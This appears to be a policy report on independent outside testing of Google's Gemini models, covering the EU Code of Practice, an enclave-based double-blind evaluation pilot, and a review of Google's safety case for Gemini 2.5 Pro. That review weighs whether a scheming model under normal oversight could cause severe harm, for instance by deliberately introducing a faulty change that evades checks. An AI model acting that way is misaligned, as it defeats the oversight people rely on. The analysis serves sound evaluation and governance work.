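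Google can reasonably reply that its experts know how the model's safeguards work, can compare findings from several testers on one scale, and are responsible for the decision to release the model. Testers' interpretations aren't necessarily neutral either, since an alarming result can bring them attention and new funding.

This is a good argument for letting Google interpret the results, but not for making its interpretation the only public one. Google did publish unfavorable findings on Gemini 3 Pro, but readers can't tell whether it left others out. Letting testers choose their own methods makes them more likely to find real problems, but it doesn't help the public learn about those problems.

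### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, published in July 2025 (European Commission, 2025), sets a stricter standard than letting developers choose their testers freely. It covers general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable ones. It defines an independent external evaluator as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer and reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control.

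Under the definition, payment alone doesn't rule out independence. The Code doesn't set a percentage, but a tester that earns 1% of its income from Google is probably not financially dependent on it, while one that earns 40% may well be. The Code mentions contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies as ways to keep evaluators free from control.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to their own staff. To qualify, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk, technical skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. They must also agree to protect confidential business information if they need access to it. Appendix 3.4 sets out what the developer has to provide:

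- Adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safety mitigations.
- Information, such as the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything), relevant training data and earlier test results.
- Enough time to design, debug, run and analyze the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.
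- Enough computing power, staff and engineering support, including help to find software bugs or refusals that make the model look less capable than it is.

The Code's example of 20 business days is four weeks. Google's longest testing window for Gemini 3.1 Pro was shorter, at most three weeks. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the longest window was between three and five weeks, so it could have been shorter or longer than the Code's example.

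The shortfall for 3.1 Pro doesn't prove a breach. The Code gives the 20 days as an example, and that period includes design and analysis, some of which a tester can do without access to the model. The survey answer also covers only continuous access. But Google would need to explain why less time was enough.

Appendix 3.5 also contains the ban on storing or analyzing test data without the evaluators' permission, which Google's no-logging statement for 2.5 Pro fits.

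### The exceptions and the reports to the EU

A developer may do without independent evaluators in two situations. One is when it can't find qualified evaluators despite starting its search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying those it identifies. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable.

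The other is that the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The new model must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen. Its scores on relevant benchmarks must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from negligible differences or minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. There must also be no other known difference, such as in its abilities or safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

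This test seems stricter than the rule in Google's Frontier Safety Framework, which lets Google skip a full reassessment if it thinks its earlier reasoning still stands. For example, Google could treat Gemini 3.1 Pro as an update to 3 Pro under its own framework, but the model's sharp rise in situational awareness would make it hard to call it similarly safe on loss of control under the Code. Outsiders tested 3.1 Pro, so Google may not have needed the exception.

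The Code also requires developers to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why they chose their evaluators, or why they had none. The Model Report must include any available evaluators' reports, as far as confidentiality obligations allow, and evaluators must be able to keep control over publishing their findings. This is weaker than a right to publish, because a confidentiality agreement could still restrict what evaluators make public.

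The AI Office gets the Model Report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets only a summary, and only if one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The developer may remove sensitive commercial information from the summary. EU officials may therefore know why Google chose a particular tester even if Google has never told the public.

### What the EU can enforce

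The European Commission lists Google as a signatory of the Code. Signing is voluntary, and a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the AI Act, the law behind the Code. The Commission has said it will focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the Code.

The law's rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), enforcement can include recalls, access to models and requests for information. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) that fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

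Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro and 2.5 Pro before the rules applied. Gemini 3 Pro came out during the year when the rules applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Gemini 4 Argon, from October 2026, is therefore the best case for checking whether enforceable rules have changed the terms of outside testing.

The powers belong to the Commission. Neither appendix gives testers a procedure for demanding more time or deeper access, or gives members of the public a way to obtain a report. The Code could make testing considerably more independent without outsiders being able to tell.

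### How the double-blind pilot worked

Google's double-blind pilot of August 2026 dealt with one of the seven parts, who sees the test material. In an ordinary API test, a promise not to log the questions can't rule out an accidental leak into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the pilot, cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models.

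A model can look safer than it is if test questions leak into its training data. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of new requests but only 1% of those it saw in training. If 30% of the test questions have leaked, the tester will measure a rate of 7.3% (0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 1%), about a quarter below the rate for new requests.

The pilot avoided this with a secure enclave, a protected environment inside a computer. The computer's chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the company that runs the computer shouldn't be able to read it. The chip also produces a fingerprint of the enclave's software, signed with a secret built into the chip during manufacture. Both parties can check that the fingerprint matches the software they expect before they send anything.

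Trask and colleagues describe the procedure in these steps:

1. The developer prepares the model's weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares the test questions and the evaluation code.
2. One party starts an enclave on a cloud service. It can switch the enclave off but has no other special control over it.
3. Each party requests the signed fingerprint and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, they exchange mock versions of the model or the test to practice with.
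5. Both upload their real material in encrypted form. They may black out secret parts of their code.
6. Each party reviews the other's code. Software checks that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, which can't send data out of the enclave.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and releases the result to one or both parties, as they agreed beforehand.

OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes two evaluations with this method. OpenMined is the nonprofit that develops PySyft, the software that managed the exchange. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, ran the first evaluation. It used unreleased questions from MLCommons, the organization behind the AILuminate safety benchmark. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran the second with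 its own questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

The MLCommons questions came from a reserve that no model had processed before. They covered subjects including weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them.

Trask and colleagues report no scores, so their paper shows that the method can work but not how safely the model behaved. OpenMined says that AVERI and MLCommons have also published accounts of the pilot, where readers could look for results.

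The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which had already been released. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, more than a year before Google announced the pilot, and Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite* page lists an evaluation of a preview from June 2025. The pilot is not evidence that Google's newest models go through such tests, though an older, smaller model was a sensible choice for trying out a new method.

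### What the pilot solves and what it leaves open

The enclave protected the test questions much better than a promise not to log them, but the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. An enclave is secure mainly because the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to break it. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the owner of the model.

Trask and colleagues are open about three further weaknesses, although half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation:

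- Some of Google's code for running the model relied on proprietary functions that the evaluators could not fully inspect. AVERI knew about this and accepted the overall setup.
- Outsiders can read the source code of the enclave's operating system, but they can't independently rebuild the exact version that ran, because the process requires private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the report that contained the software fingerprint.

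This means the claim that Google "cannot see" the questions depends partly on Google's honesty, though much less than in an ordinary API test. None of this suggests that Google saw them.

The method leaves the choice of testers entirely to the developer, which can decline to work with any it doesn't like. The developer can also veto any test, because no code runs until both sides approve it. OpenMined says the funder Coefficient Giving has made a multi-year commitment to this work, and it lists Google among its early funders. The source of funding matters less for OpenMined than it would for a tester, because outsiders can inspect the PySyft code.

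Who interprets the results depends on what the parties agree. AVERI judged the answers in its part of the pilot, which gave it more independence than the testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro had. Another evaluator could use the same enclave and still let the developer rate how severe the results are. The encryption also does not affect who may publish.

If a tester finds a jailbreak but keeps the prompt secret from Google, Google can't reproduce the problem or fix it. The tester would have to reveal at least some examples and could no longer use them as secret questions. The method therefore seems better suited to fixed benchmarks that testers want to reuse than to red teaming, where the developer needs the details.

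Using the method on the largest models will also take work. The pilot ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip, while leading models need many machines. Trask and colleagues name scaling up as the next step, but they see the main obstacle as the human effort that legal agreements and code reviews require. A tester with three weeks of access before a release could easily spend much of that time on those agreements and reviews.

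### How far reviewers can get with public documents

Barrett and colleagues worked under almost the opposite conditions. They controlled their own method, interpretation and conclusions, but had little access to Google. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's scheming inability safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

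The safety case has the same two steps as Google's argument about Gemini 3 Pro: severe harm requires both situational awareness and exceptional stealth, and the model lacks at least one of them.

The reviewers could examine Google's argument without Google's help, and they found its first step poorly supported. In that step, Google claims that people under normal oversight can't cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. Google describes its evidence as threat modeling and examples, but the reviewers found neither in the paper.

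They also offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a software error sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In each case, one faulty change that got past the ordinary checks was enough to cause the damage, without any exceptional stealth.

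The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both cases were accidents, while Google's argument concerns a model that pursues its own goals. But such a model could deliberately introduce a similar error to cause damage, so the examples do weaken the claim that severe harm requires exceptional stealth.

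The reviewers could not settle several basic facts from the published documents:

- whether Google used the safety case to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 or wrote it only as research
- what Google means by "severe harm", which is why the reviewers had to set their own threshold
- whether the case covers only the model itself or also its tools, memory and safeguards
- whether "internal deployment" means use by Google DeepMind or by all of Google, with about 185,000 employees

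Google could answer each of these questions in a few sentences. Without the answers, the reviewers could show that the argument has gaps but not how much those gaps matter. For example, a gap would be more worrying if the model helped to maintain Google Search than if only a small research team used it.

The review was possible only because Google had published the case, including its evaluation tasks, and the reviewers praise the company for doing so. Their work shows that outsiders can produce useful criticism without the developer's permission. It also shows why such criticism can't replace outside testing, since the freedom to publish findings is of limited use to reviewers who lack the facts.

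### Security as a reason to limit access

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examine why developers restrict what testers can do. They wrote the study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security research institute, after three workshops and consultations that involved 39 experts in all. They identify seven security risks:

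- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities, for example by training another model on its answers
- manipulation of the model
- jailbreaks and other ways around its safeguards
- accidental exposure of confidential material
- stolen or misused login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

Several of these risks exist even if a tester has no access to the weights. For example, an account that nobody closes could let a former employee keep using an unreleased model with its filters off. It is normal security practice to keep access periods short and give each tester only the access they need, and Hurel and colleagues recommend both.

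Google supported the project, which matters because the study discusses reasons to restrict access to models like Google's. Hurel and colleagues argue, however, that when risks are poorly understood, developers limit access out of caution and outside evaluators lack the information they need. They map different kinds of access against the risks so that developers can choose protections that fit each test.

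The field is also small, which makes it difficult to separate developers and testers completely. Pegah Maham of Google and George Balston of AVERI both contributed to the RUSI study and co-wrote the double-blind report. Such cooperation is probably necessary to build secure testing methods, and it is not a sign of improper influence, but it is a reason to disclose working relationships as well as payments.

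Security is a good reason for Google to vet testers, limit their access and protect the test material, but it is very little reason for Google to control who judges how serious a finding is or whether a tester may say publicly that Google's summary is fair.

### The seven parts for four Gemini models

The table compares the terms for four Gemini models. "Google" means Google has stated the point, and "tester" would mean a tester has confirmed it. "Not disclosed" means the relevant Google account omits it. "Open" means the answer still needs checking in Google's technical or safety report on that model, and doesn't imply that Google has withheld anything.

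| Part | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro | 3 Pro | 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Open | Google: chosen for expertise | Google: chosen for expertise and experience | Open |
| Payment | Open | Google: paid for their time. Amounts not disclosed | Open | Open |
| Method | Google: gave testers feedback on what to evaluate next | Google: testers chose | Google: testers chose | Open |
| Access | Google: black-box, adjustable filters, "a number of weeks" | Google: black-box, filters off, longest window three to five weeks | Google: "a similar earlier version". Safeguards not disclosed | Google: early access for the US government. Other terms open |
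| Test material | Google: testers presented their work during the tests | Google: no logging, but sharing where agreed | Open | Open |
| Interpretation | Open | Google: its own experts rated severity | Google: its own experts reviewed the findings | Open |
| Publication | Google described the tests in its technical report. Testers' rights open | Google wrote the reports. Testers' rights not disclosed | Google summarized the findings. Testers' rights open | Open |

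The table contains no confirmation from the testers. Every answer in it relies on Google's own statements, including the answers that suggest the testers were independent.

The column for 2.5 Pro is the fullest, largely because the Future of Life Institute asked specific questions. Google says that the testers of that model were free to choose their methods, but that Google chose and paid them, set the terms of access, judged the severity of their findings and wrote the reports. This supports calling the testers independent in how they tested the model, but not in how their findings were reported to the public. The answers for 3 Pro are less detailed but support the same conclusion.

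For Argon, the most useful statement Google's safety report could include is that testers may publish without Google's approval, because they could then confirm or correct the other entries themselves.
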